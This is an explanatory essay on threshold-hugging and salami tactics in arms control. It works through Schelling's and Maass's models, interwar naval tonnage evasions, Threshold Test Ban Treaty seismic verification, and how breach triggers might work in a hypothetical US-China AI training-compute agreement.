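# Threshold-Hugging and Salami Tactics in Arms Control and AI Agreements

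## What it means to stay just below a limit or breach it in small steps

Arms control agreements often set numerical limits. Treaties have capped the tonnage of warships, the yield of nuclear tests and the range of missiles, and laws and proposals on artificial intelligence now use the amount of computing that goes into training a model in much the same way. A fixed boundary between permitted and forbidden conduct, usually numerical, is called a *bright-line limit*. Both sides know in advance where the limit lies, so a state that wants as much as it can get of what the limit restricts can stay just below it or breach it in small steps.

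A state can stay just within a limit while gaining as much as possible of what the limit exists to prevent, which is called *threshold-hugging*. It can also breach the limit slightly, wait, and then breach it a little further. This is a form of *salami tactics*, a series of small gains or breaches that are each too minor to provoke a serious response. Threshold-hugging is lawful and breaching a limit in steps is not, though people often call both cheating. A state may do both in turn, as Iran did under its 2015 nuclear deal, the leading modern example.

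### One limit, four kinds of conduct

Suppose a treaty allows two rivals, A and B, 100 long-range missiles each.

A is threshold-hugging if it keeps exactly the 100 missiles the treaty allows but fits them with heavier warheads and fills a warehouse with engines and casings for 50 more. The treaty does not mention those parts. B's generals may be right that the balance has shifted, but A has not broken the treaty, and B agreed to the limit. If B wants to ban the stockpile, it needs a differently written treaty, perhaps one with an *anti-avoidance clause*, which prohibits conduct designed to defeat a limit even when the party stays within it.

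Now suppose A fields 102 missiles and explains that two old ones are awaiting the scrapyard. B protests. The next year A has 105, then 109. A is using salami tactics, a series of breaches that each look too small to be worth a crisis.

In covert cheating, state A shows inspectors 100 missiles and hides 40 in a tunnel. This depends on state B not finding out, whereas salami tactics can often work even when the rival is watching.

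A can also breach the limit openly. It announces that it no longer accepts the limit, gives its reasons and starts building towards 150. B then does not have to detect the breach and only has to decide how to respond.

The categories can overlap. If a state announces a series of small breaches one at a time, they are both declared and sliced. Imprecise monitoring can also make the categories hard to tell apart. If B's satellites can count A's missiles only to within three either way, a count of 102 could mean that A is complying or in breach. The *measurement margin* is the range around the limit within which monitors cannot distinguish compliance from breach. Within that range, B cannot know whether A is hugging the threshold or has started slicing.

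### From a Hungarian purge to Cold War strategy

The term "salami tactics" came from Budapest. In Hungary's election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won 56 per cent of the vote and the Communists 17, yet by 1948 the Communists ran the country. Their leader, Mátyás Rákosi, explained how in a speech to party members in February 1952, *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi 1952). He said the Communists made the Smallholders expel their own members a group at a time, beginning with 21 deputies in March 1946 after a demonstration of more than 40,000 workers. "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'," he said. The joke was already circulating before the speech. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, reproduces a dictionary citation from June 1947 in which people in Budapest remark that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami".

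In the speech the phrase refers to the purge, but Rákosi also described a wider method. The party "measured possible reactions carefully" and began with modest demands, so that opponents had no reason to mobilise. It first asked for government control of the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. Industry was then nationalised in four or five phases over several years. TIME magazine, reporting on the published version in April 1952, noted that Rákosi made an exception for the secret police, which he wanted to control fully from the first day.

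A victor's account of how cleverly he planned his victory should be treated with some suspicion. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argues that commentators imposed the pattern on eastern Europe afterwards and that events were more muddled and opportunistic. The same caution is useful in arms control, where a run of small breaches can come from a plan or from a government improvising.

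The economist and strategist Thomas Schelling brought salami tactics into deterrence theory. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he credits their invention to children. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, since he is not yet "in". Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. Then he wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

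Salami tactics work, Schelling argues, because nearly every commitment is vague at the edges. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray over its border, so some trespasses are too small to trigger the commitment, and usually nobody knows exactly where the threshold is. An intruder can probe for it by stopping a convoy or overflying a border, "pretending the trespass was inadvertent or unauthorized if one meets resistance". The pretence softens the reaction and lets the intruder withdraw without having backed down. If nobody objects, the intruder goes further and the first trespass becomes a precedent.

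Small steps work best, Schelling adds, where no sharp qualitative division separates a minor transgression from a major affront. A numerical limit creates a sharp division in law. If the limit is 100 missiles, the 101st is a breach. In military terms, though, the 101st missile is much like the 100th, so the generals, who will have most of the say in whether to respond, still see only a gradual change.

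Schelling also warned that "Salami tactics do not always work." The Soviet Union tried them in Cuba until the United States reacted, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold for responding. Ambiguity can also help the defender, who cannot respond to everything but might gain from a reputation for sometimes responding unreasonably. Schelling compares this to placing an occasional booby trap at random when reliable trip-wires are too hard to get.

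### When a rival accepts a small loss

The political scientist Richard Maass (2021) turned Schelling's observations into a formal model in *Salami Tactics*. Its basic unit is the *fait accompli*, a change one side makes without the other's consent, which the other must then accept or reverse at some loss to itself. A fait accompli can be a single decisive act, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, or it can be gradual. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, classes salami tactics as the gradual kind. Threshold-hugging is not a fait accompli, because the rival consented to the limit when it signed the agreement.

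In the model, a state first decides whether to make a small change. If it does, it loses *c* in making the change, gains influence *i*, and may expect further gains *x*<sub>S</sub> later. Its rival then either accepts the change or retaliates. If the rival accepts, it loses *i* and expects a further loss *x*<sub>R</sub> from later encroachments. If it retaliates, it loses *r* in doing so, inflicts a punishment *u*, and reverses the change with probability *v*.

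Accepting therefore costs the rival *i* + *x*<sub>R</sub>. Retaliating costs it *r*, plus the same loss multiplied by the chance that the reversal fails, (1 − *v*)(*i* + *x*<sub>R</sub>). Setting the two side by side, the rival accepts whenever

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*<sub>R</sub>).

The rival accepts the change when it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save in present and future influence. If the change is irreversible, *v* is zero, and the rival accepts it however little it would lose by retaliating.

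The state works this out beforehand. If it thinks the rival will accept with probability *p*, it goes ahead when

[1 − *v*(1 − *p*)](*i* + *x*<sub>S</sub>) > *c* + (1 − *p*)*u*.

The left side is what it stands to gain, discounted by the chance of reversal, and the right side is the cost of the move plus the expected punishment. When acceptance is certain, this reduces to *i* + *x*<sub>S</sub> > *c*, so the gains need only exceed the cost of the move itself.

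Maass draws five conditions from the algebra and illustrates them with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819. A state is most likely to use salami tactics when:

1. Retaliation would cost the rival a great deal. Spain faced revolts across its American empire and could not afford a war.
2. The rival has little chance of reversing the change. By 1818 Andrew Jackson had seized every Spanish fort in Florida but one.
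3. The move is cheap. President Madison began in West Florida by sending a single agent to encourage a rebellion.
4. The rival has little fear of further encroachment. Madison and Monroe blamed each intrusion on private adventurers or disobedient officers, which is Schelling's pretence of inadvertence practised as policy.
5. The state itself expects further gains. Baton Rouge came first, then Mobile, then the rest.

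A state may also go ahead even though it expects punishment, provided the gain is large enough and unlikely to be reversed. Maass interprets Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea this way, as sanctions were almost certain but there was no serious prospect of military reversal.

Maass chose both cases because they fitted the model's assumptions, so they show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does. He does not examine cases in which states held back, leaving those to later research. But he does cite Dan Altman's finding that, since the First World War, land seizures by fait accompli have outnumbered gains won through coercive threats by about nine to one.

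Both of Maass's cases concern land. He suggests that the concept could apply in any competitive arena, but applying it to arms control is an extension, and parts of the model fit imperfectly. The model treats every gain for one side as a loss for the other, whereas rivals sign arms treaties because both expect to gain from restraint. Retaliation can burden B far less, since B can answer A's extra missiles by building some of its own instead of going to war. Some gains are also harder to reverse than others, since a state can scrap surplus missiles but cannot unlearn what it learned by testing them. The inequality still applies if *i* stands for military advantage, but its values would be quite different.

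### Five slices

A made-up example shows how the trap works. Suppose B loses 10 units by retaliating, with an 80 per cent chance of undoing what A has done. A takes five slices, and B loses 3 units from each.

If A had taken everything in one move, B would have lost 15 units. Retaliating would have used up 10 units but saved 12 on average (0.8 × 15), so B would have retaliated. Retaliating against a single slice also uses up 10 units but saves only 2.4 on average (0.8 × 3). B therefore lets all five slices pass and loses 15 units, although fighting back would have used up 10.

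The obvious reply is that B should look ahead, which is what Maass's *x*<sub>R</sub> is for. The table shows how much B can expect to save at each slice under three assumptions about what retaliation can achieve. B should act only where the expected saving exceeds 10.

| Slice | Retaliation undoes this slice only | It undoes this slice and prevents all later ones | It undoes every slice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
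| 1 | 2.4 | 12.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12.0 |

Foresight helps B only at the first slice, because by the second too little remains to be saved. But B has the least evidence of a campaign at that point. With these numbers, it would have to be about 79 per cent sure that the other four slices were coming. A government would struggle to persuade its own parliament, let alone its allies, to be that confident on the evidence of two surplus missiles.

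In the last column, B can wait because retaliation can still undo everything A has taken. B then has reason to act at the fifth slice, provided it has been adding up the slices. A *cumulative trigger* makes this part of the agreement by adding up small breaches over time instead of judging each alone. It is useful only where late retaliation can still undo early gains.

### After detection

Much of the debate on arms control has concerned how to catch violators. Fred Iklé, later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this was only half the problem. His RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain even if caught. A January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* raised the same point under the title "After Detection—What?"

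Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. Iklé thought world opinion would do little because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions would influence cautious violators more than bold ones, and the injured state might not want to risk other policies it cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. They deter poorly because a violator gains if there is no response and is no worse off than before if there is one. Punitive measures involve rearming beyond the old balance and ending negotiated restraint. They might deter, but only if the injured state is visibly ready to bear a heavier defence burden and risk a faster arms race.

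This scheme has particular trouble with small steps. In the missile example, a restorative response to A's two extra missiles is to let B add two more, which does A almost no harm. A punitive response means giving up the treaty over two missiles. B will hesitate to do that, and its allies will probably hesitate longer. Roberts notes that American officials in the Cold War learned to distinguish militarily significant Soviet cheating from the rest, and that under treaties with many parties even serious cheating may threaten only a few of them. For example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

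The evidence is rarely as clear as a missile count. Krass argued in SIPRI's *Technology and politics* (1985) that a satellite photograph can at best show that an activity is suspicious, and that calling it a violation is far more subjective and inseparable from the politics of the moment. A government that doesn't want to respond can usually find a reason to doubt that a violation occurred.

### Triggers, and how one would work in an AI pledge

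An agreement can settle some of this beforehand by defining a *breach trigger*, the event or finding that entitles a party to respond or releases it from its own commitment. General treaty law provides one, *material breach*, which is a violation serious enough to let other parties suspend or end the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) limits the term to unjustified repudiation and violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The cap of 100 missiles is surely essential, but lawyers could argue for a long time over whether 102 missiles amount to a material breach.

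Negotiators can also write their own trigger, as either a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance which facts count, such as having more than 100 missiles on any inspection day. A *discretionary standard* states the test in general words, such as "significant non-performance", and leaves someone to judge whether it has been met. Legal theorists have long debated which works better.

Triggers matter a lot for AI because governments are unlikely to restrain themselves unconditionally. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. The natural reply is a reciprocal pledge, in which each side's promise holds only while the other keeps the same promise. The US and China have made one joint statement in this area, in November 2024, that humans and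 not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It was short and non-binding, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*. More ambitious texts have been proposed, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical American-Chinese agreement with a threshold set in *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Each side must declare any training run above the threshold in advance and let monitors follow it. These runs can be of any size, provided they are declared and monitored. The parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences, which escalate from closer inspection to suspended market access.

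Suppose one party trains a model just under the threshold and declares nothing. It has complied, so no trigger should fire, even if better algorithms make that model as capable as one the threshold was supposed to catch, which Daley expects to happen. Now suppose it conducts an undeclared run 2 per cent over the threshold. If any excess releases the other side, a trivial breach can end the agreement, or the other side overlooks it and both learn that the trigger won't be enforced. If only a "significant" breach counts, the first party can commit a series of small breaches, each below whatever its rival turns out to consider significant.

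When retaliation means release from a pledge, it may do the injured side very little harm, particularly if its own companies wanted to go ahead all along. By Maass's inequality, a low *r* makes retaliation credible. But it also gives a government that has tired of the agreement a reason to look for breaches, and it recovers nothing, because the violator keeps the model. Daley warns that a regime which discovers a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In Maass's terms, *v* has by then fallen to about zero, so a trigger meant to stop the run has to respond to something monitors can see while the chips are still running.

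## Warship tonnage limits, 1922–1936

Large warships take years to build in yards that are hard to hide, which made them an early candidate for numerical limits. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, and some AI proposals now cite it as a precedent. Two more naval treaties followed in London, in 1930 and 1936. None of the three provided for inspection. Each navy reported the tonnage of its own ships, and the others had to decide whether to trust the figures.

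### The limits and the treaty ton

The Washington treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also capped each country's total capital-ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. Britain believed it needed 70 to police its empire, far more than the Americans or Japanese wanted. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the dispute became so heated that the negotiators dropped any limit on cruiser numbers.

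A ship's weight changes as it takes on fuel or shells, so the treaty also had to specify the load at which displacement was measured. *Standard displacement* was the weight of the complete ship, fully manned and ready for sea, with ammunition, provisions and drinking water on board but no fuel or reserve boiler water. The Americans had objected to counting fuel because their ships had to carry enough to cross the Pacific. Under a limit that included fuel, they would have had less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. In practice no ship was ever in the standard condition, so nobody could measure standard displacement directly.

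The 1930 London treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) added the missing totals for the United States, Britain and Japan. It allowed 18 heavy cruisers, defined as those with guns above 6.1 inches, for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It limited each country's light cruisers by total tonnage instead. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty.

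### Building up to 10,000 tons

The negotiators at Washington based the cruiser limit on an existing British design, the Hawkins class. Within a few years the maximum had become the normal size for a new heavy cruiser, and people called such ships "treaty cruisers". Building to the limit in this way was lawful, and it is an example of threshold-hugging. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in treaty cruisers during the 1920s, in which France and Japan built heavily to make up for their inferiority in capital ships.

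The 1930 London Naval Treaty shows how common it had become to build cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers totaling 180,000 tons, an average of exactly 10,000 tons each. Britain's allowance averaged about 9,800 tons per ship and Japan's about 9,000.

Weapons and Warfare explains that Britain could not afford 10,000-ton cruisers in the numbers it needed, so it tried to lower the limit. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, it proposed a class of light cruisers of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns, but the conference failed. Britain obtained a separate class for light cruisers in 1930, but their limit remained 10,000 tons. Building smaller cruisers unilaterally was unattractive because they might have to fight full-size foreign ones.

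The limit probably led Britain to build larger cruisers than it otherwise would have, since the Admiralty wanted many cheap ones but ended up matching expensive ones. The case is weaker for the other navies. Battleship building was suspended for ten years, so ambitious navies had good reason to spend their money on cruisers, the next size down, and would probably have built up to whatever ceiling the treaty set.

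The same limit also stopped the competition from going further, because the treaty defined any new warship above 10,000 tons, other than a carrier, as a capital ship. A navy that wanted a 15,000-ton cruiser would have had to count it against its scarce battleship tonnage, and few would have thought that worthwhile. The 1936 treaty reinforced the gap between cruisers and capital ships by banning new capital ships of less than 17,500 tons until 1943, so that nobody could build an old-style treaty cruiser and call it a small battleship. This served as an anti-avoidance clause, though the drafters used a second tonnage limit instead of a general prohibition.

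### Allowances and exemptions

Both treaties contained exceptions, and navies used them. The Washington treaty prohibited the reconstruction of old capital ships except to protect them against air and submarine attack. For that purpose, a navy could add to each ship up to 3,000 tons of deck armour and bulges, the outer compartments that absorb a torpedo's explosion. Thicker decks also protected ships against long-range gunfire, though according to Naval Gazing the delegates had probably not realised this.

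Japan at first kept closely to these terms. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes how, from 1924, Japan rebuilt its Kongo-class battlecruisers with better deck and underwater protection but left their propulsion unchanged, so the ships became slower. By 1931 they were nearly as well protected as battleships, so Japan reclassified three of them as battleships.

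Italy's rebuilding of the battleship *Giulio Cesare* is harder to fit within the wording. The treaty listed the ship at 22,500 metric tons, or about 22,150 treaty tons. *Shipping Wonders of the World* gave its displacement after the 1936 reconstruction as 25,000 tons, which would put the increase just inside the 3,000-ton allowance. But the ship's speed had risen from 22 to 27 knots and its horsepower from 31,000 to 75,000, and the special exceptions for Italy covered armour and guns but not engines. However, Osprey Publishing reports an informal understanding at London in 1930 that modernisation could go beyond what the powers had envisaged at Washington, so it is arguable whether Italy broke the rule.

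The powers also disagreed about whether a navy could alter the guns on its old ships to fire at a higher angle, which increased their range. The United States initially thought the treaty prohibited this, but later adopted Britain's view that it did not. No court could settle the meaning, so a party that followed the stricter reading had shorter-ranged guns.

The United States also interpreted the treaty creatively. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The US Navy could not make the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* effective carriers within that limit, so it argued that the 3,000-ton refit allowance applied to them too. For most of their careers, it listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk, although they displaced 36,000. The asterisk matters because the United States was stretching a provision on a legal argument it was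 willing to state.

Japan also tried to avoid the limits by building ships too small to count. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against the carrier totals. Japan designed the *Ryujo* to stay under this threshold. The 1930 treaty removed the threshold by extending the definition to any carrier "whatever its displacement", but it exempted all surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan then packed destroyer-type guns and torpedo tubes into torpedo boats designed to stay below 600 tons. One of them, the top-heavy *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934.

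### Under-declared tonnage

The practices described so far were lawful, or at least arguably so. Reporting a false tonnage was a covert breach. The table compares reported and actual standard displacements in treaty tons of 2,240 pounds. The actual figures are approximate, except for the *Gorizia*.

| Ship | Limit | Declared | Actual | Excess over declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
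| *Mogami*, Japanese cruiser | 10,000 | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% |
| *Admiral Hipper*, German cruiser | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 40% |
| *Vittorio Veneto*, Italian battleship | 35,000 | 35,000 | 40,500 | 16% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | 35,000 | 41,000 | 17% |

The cruisers are clearer evidence than the two battleships, which entered service in 1940, when no treaty was in force. Naval Gazing notes that nearly all the treaty battleships of this generation were overweight on completion for that reason. But Italy had laid down the *Vittorio Veneto* in 1934, under the Washington limits, and the press accepted its declared size. A report in Papers Past's *Sea Terror*, citing the naval correspondent of *The Times*, predicted that the new Italian battleships would reach but not exceed the 35,000-ton maximum.

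Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty. In 1935 it agreed with Britain to limit its navy to 35 per cent of British naval strength and to follow the Washington and London limits, as Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) recounts.

The *Mogami* is an odd case because Japan declared it well below the limit for an individual ship. Wikipedia's *Mogami-class cruiser* gives its reported displacement as 8,500 tons and its actual displacement as about 11,000. The low figure helped Japan because its light cruisers could total only 100,450 tons. Four ships of the class would have counted for 34,000 tons but actually displaced about 44,000, so the false figure gained Japan about 10,000 tons, roughly a tenth of its allowance. A reader of Naval Gazing also points out that Japan built the turret rings to the size used for 8-inch guns, and the navy did fit 8-inch guns once the treaties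 had lapsed. This was like state A's warehouse of missile parts in the earlier example, except that A had declared its missiles honestly.

The limit constrained even navies that broke it. Italy's naval command wanted the *Gorizia*'s class to have an armour belt 200 millimetres thick, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots, but the designers could not fit all this within 10,000 tons. The command agreed to exceed the limit but told them to save all the weight they could, so they reduced the belt to 150 millimetres and removed the torpedo tubes. Naval Gazing argues more generally that a rival was better off facing a nominally 10,000-ton cruiser that actually displaced 12,000 tons than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns.

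The limits on capital ships had a larger effect, at least on paper. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of these ships under the treaty, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), and Japan abandoned 14 that were incomplete or still being planned. How much of this would have happened anyway is disputed. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, argues that the treaty endorsed decisions governments had already made. In 1919, for example, Britain had told its armed forces to base their budget requests on the Ten Year Rule. Naval Gazing also expresses doubt that the British and American governments would have tolerated another naval race. Costlow's argument explains the tonnage totals better than it explains the cruisers, whose designers were plainly struggling to meet the tonnage limit.

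### Suspicion without inspection

The Washington treaty required the owner of each new capital ship or carrier to report its length, beam and draught as well as its tonnage, and the 1930 treaty extended this to cruisers and most smaller warships. A floating ship displaces its own weight in water, so a rival navy's architects could estimate the tonnage from the dimensions and compare it with the reported figure.

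Draught was the weak point in judging a ship's tonnage from outside. The *Gorizia* was about 180 metres long at the waterline and 21 wide. If the outline of the hull filled about 70 per cent of that rectangle, each extra metre of draught meant roughly 2,600 more tons. The ship's illegal 1,712 tons therefore lowered it in the water by only about 65 centimetres, while a full load of fuel and water, which did not count towards the limit, lowered it by another metre. An observer on the quay could not tell illegal weight from fuel and water without knowing how full the tanks were. *Naval Gazing* estimates that a navy could falsify the draught and hide perhaps 30 per cent of excess weight before the cheating became increasingly obvious. All but one of the ships in the table fall within that margin.

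In August 1936 an aviation fuel tank exploded aboard the cruiser *Gorizia* after it left Tangier, and the ship put into Gibraltar for repairs. British officials got a much closer look at it in dry dock and concluded that it was over the limit, but Britain made no formal complaint.

A complaint would have been unattractive. The Washington treaty had no provision for responding to a breach. A party could ask for a conference if a change of circumstances affected its security, or give two years' notice of termination, which would end the treaty for everyone. By then the treaty had only four months left to run. In terms of Maass's model, the chance of reversing the breach was close to zero, because Italy was very unlikely to scrap a cruiser it had commissioned five years earlier.

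### The escalator clause

An *escalator clause* lets parties exceed a limit in response to another state's shipbuilding without ending the treaty. Under the simple version in the 1930 treaty, if a party thought that building by a country not bound by the cruiser limits materially affected its security, it could announce how much more it needed and build that much. The other parties could then make a proportionate increase.

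The United States, Britain and France adopted a more elaborate version in the 1936 treaty, after Japan walked out of the negotiations. Article 25, in the text given by NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, applied when a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it proposed and why. The parties would then consult to try to keep any departures from the limits as small as possible. Unless they agreed otherwise, all parties, including those that had given no notice, could exceed the limits three months after the first notice.

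The trigger was thus a fact about a ship, but each party largely judged the size of its own response, since it could go as far as "he considers such departures necessary". The change in the main gun limit required no judgement. The limit was 14 inches, but would rise to 16 if any of the Washington powers had failed to accept it by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose.

The drafters also considered threshold-hugging by their own partners. Under Article 26, a party could alter its building programme if circumstances changed, but another party's construction within the limits did not count as such a change. For cruisers, they chose the opposite rule. The new limit was 8,000 tons with guns of at most 6.1 inches, but if any country, even another party, built enough of these permitted ships to worry a party, that party could return to building 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns.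 Neither rule dealt with a party that lied about its tonnage. The treaty's only safeguard against that was better reporting, including each ship's designed speed and horsepower at least four months before construction began.

The three governments used Article 25 in 1938. They suspected that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons and asked it for an assurance that it was not. Japan refused, and they treated the refusal as sufficient grounds to act, although none of them could identify a particular ship. In June they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. Japan had begun building the *Yamato* the previous November, and the finished ship displaced more than 60,000 tons.

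## The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, 1974–1990

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the force of their underground nuclear tests. Britain could at least look at the *Gorizia* in dry dock, but neither superpower could examine the other's explosions directly. Each had to estimate their force from tremors recorded thousands of kilometres away, which makes the treaty a natural precedent for AI limits that outsiders would have to monitor. In 1984 the US government announced that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit, but many seismologists thought the same tremors showed that it had not.

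The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It banned underground weapon tests with a yield of more than 150 kilotons. A kiloton is roughly the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13. The United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990. In the meantime, both governments said they would respect the limit, and international law forbade them to defeat the purpose of a treaty they had signed. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, is the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

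### Testing up to the limit

The limit took effect only on 31 March 1976, so the treaty allowed larger tests in the 20 months after it was signed. In that time, the Soviet Union set off several explosions of 500 kilotons or more on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, according to the seismologist Sykes (1991) in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*.

Once the limit applied, both sides often tested just below it. Sykes found that many tests at Shagan River, the main Soviet site for large tests, clustered around 138 kilotons. American tests in the early 1980s clustered a little below 150, partly because the weapons laboratories were testing strategic warheads at reduced yield when a full-yield test would have broken the limit. The treaty therefore stopped full-yield tests of the larger warheads, but work on them continued. These tests were lawful, but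 many were so close to the limit that a small measurement error could make them appear to exceed it.

### From a seismic wave to a yield

An underground explosion sends out waves much as an earthquake does. Seismologists measure the size of a wave at many stations, correct for distance and take an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives the explosion's magnitude. They then convert the magnitude into a yield with the formula

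*m* = *a* + *b* log<sub>10</sub>(*Y*),

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to explosions of known yield. The US government kept its own constants secret. For the south-western part of Shagan River, Sykes published *a* = 4.483 and *b* = 0.787.

With these values, a 100-kiloton test has a magnitude of 6.06 and a 150-kiloton test 6.20. A state could therefore increase its yield by half and raise the magnitude by only 0.14. Readings of the same explosion at different stations typically scatter by 0.3 or 0.4, or by 0.10 to 0.15 after seismologists correct for differences between stations, so seismologists need to average many readings.

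Averaging does not help if all the readings are wrong in the same direction. As Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained, the United States had declassified enough yields to establish the formula accurately for its own test site in Nevada. But the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, possibly even partly molten, and absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under Shagan River is old, cold and solid. Sykes used a difference of 0.351 magnitude units between the two sites for explosions of the same size. If analysts applied the Nevada formula to a 100-kiloton Soviet test without correcting for the geology, their estimate would be

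100 × 10<sup>0.351/0.787</sup> ≈ 279 kilotons.

Even a Soviet test of 54 kilotons would seem to reach the limit. Analysts therefore subtracted a *bias correction* from the Soviet magnitudes, and their judgment of Soviet compliance depended heavily on the size of this correction. The table applies different corrections to a test of exactly 150 kilotons, assuming Sykes's figures are right.

| Correction subtracted (magnitude units) | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
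|---|---|
| None | 419 |
| 0.10 | 313 |
| 0.20 | 233 |
| 0.30 | 174 |
| 0.35 | 150 |
| 0.40 | 130 |

The right correction was hard to establish from outside the Soviet Union. Some researchers compared seismic stations in the western United States with those in the east, where the geology resembles that of Shagan River. *Seismic Source Size and Yield for Nuclear Explosions* gives their results as ranging from about 0.1 to about 0.3, so a lawful test could have been estimated at 174 kilotons or at 313.

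The last row would have worried American officials more. If the correction were too large, a test of 173 kilotons would look like one of 150. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this the only kind of error the Soviet Union could have exploited, and only if Soviet officials had guessed the Americans were making it.

### Random error near the limit

Some error remains even with the right correction. American officials usually described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. Under that definition, 95 per cent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and half would fall between 118 and 190.

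About half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will therefore appear to break the limit. Most of the apparent breaches will be small, but a state that tests often will eventually produce a large one. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the Soviet Union tested 20 devices at 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would measure 225 kilotons or more. Threshold-hugging under noisy monitoring is almost certain to produce apparent evidence of cheating, even if the state has complied with the limit.

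In 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance of two such tests both measuring that low was about one in 1,600, and of three, one in 64,000. Random error could also expose a violation by making a test look larger than it was. Milo Nordyke, who directed verification work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, told senators that a 300-kiloton explosion could look like 450 or 500.

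The office concluded that random error offers no opportunity to cheat. That is convincing for a state that wants to test at twice the limit, but less so for one using salami tactics. With the same factor-of-two uncertainty, a test of 165 kilotons has about a 61 per cent chance of measuring above 150, compared with 50 per cent for a lawful test at the limit, so it is hard to distinguish them from one measurement.

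The Office of Technology Assessment recommended judging the whole pattern of tests instead of each one, which is a statistical form of cumulative trigger. Averaging over 20 tests reduces random error to about 17 per cent if each estimate is good to within a factor of two, so a steady excess of 10 per cent could still go unnoticed. If each estimate is good to within a factor of 1.3, the error falls to about 6 per cent and the excess should be detectable. But averaging more tests cannot reveal a mistake in the bias correction, and a mistake of only 0.03 magnitude units shifts every estimate by about 9 per cent.

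### The finding of a "likely" violation

The accusations began well before the Reagan administration adopted them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* reported that a Soviet test on 14 September 1980 had yielded between 320 and 640 kilotons and so violated the treaty. Sykes and colleagues later estimated the same test at 150 kilotons, in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment reproduced. The missing bias correction could account for the whole difference, since without it a 150-kiloton test would be estimated at 419 kilotons.

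In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with seven sets of obligations. The fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984) called the evidence on nuclear testing ambiguous and admitted that the administration could not reach a definitive conclusion, but it still found that "a number of tests" were a "likely violation". It did not give their dates or yields. The administration repeated the finding in a February 1985 report, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, and again in March 1987. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the wider charges as an "anti-Soviet song and dance", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

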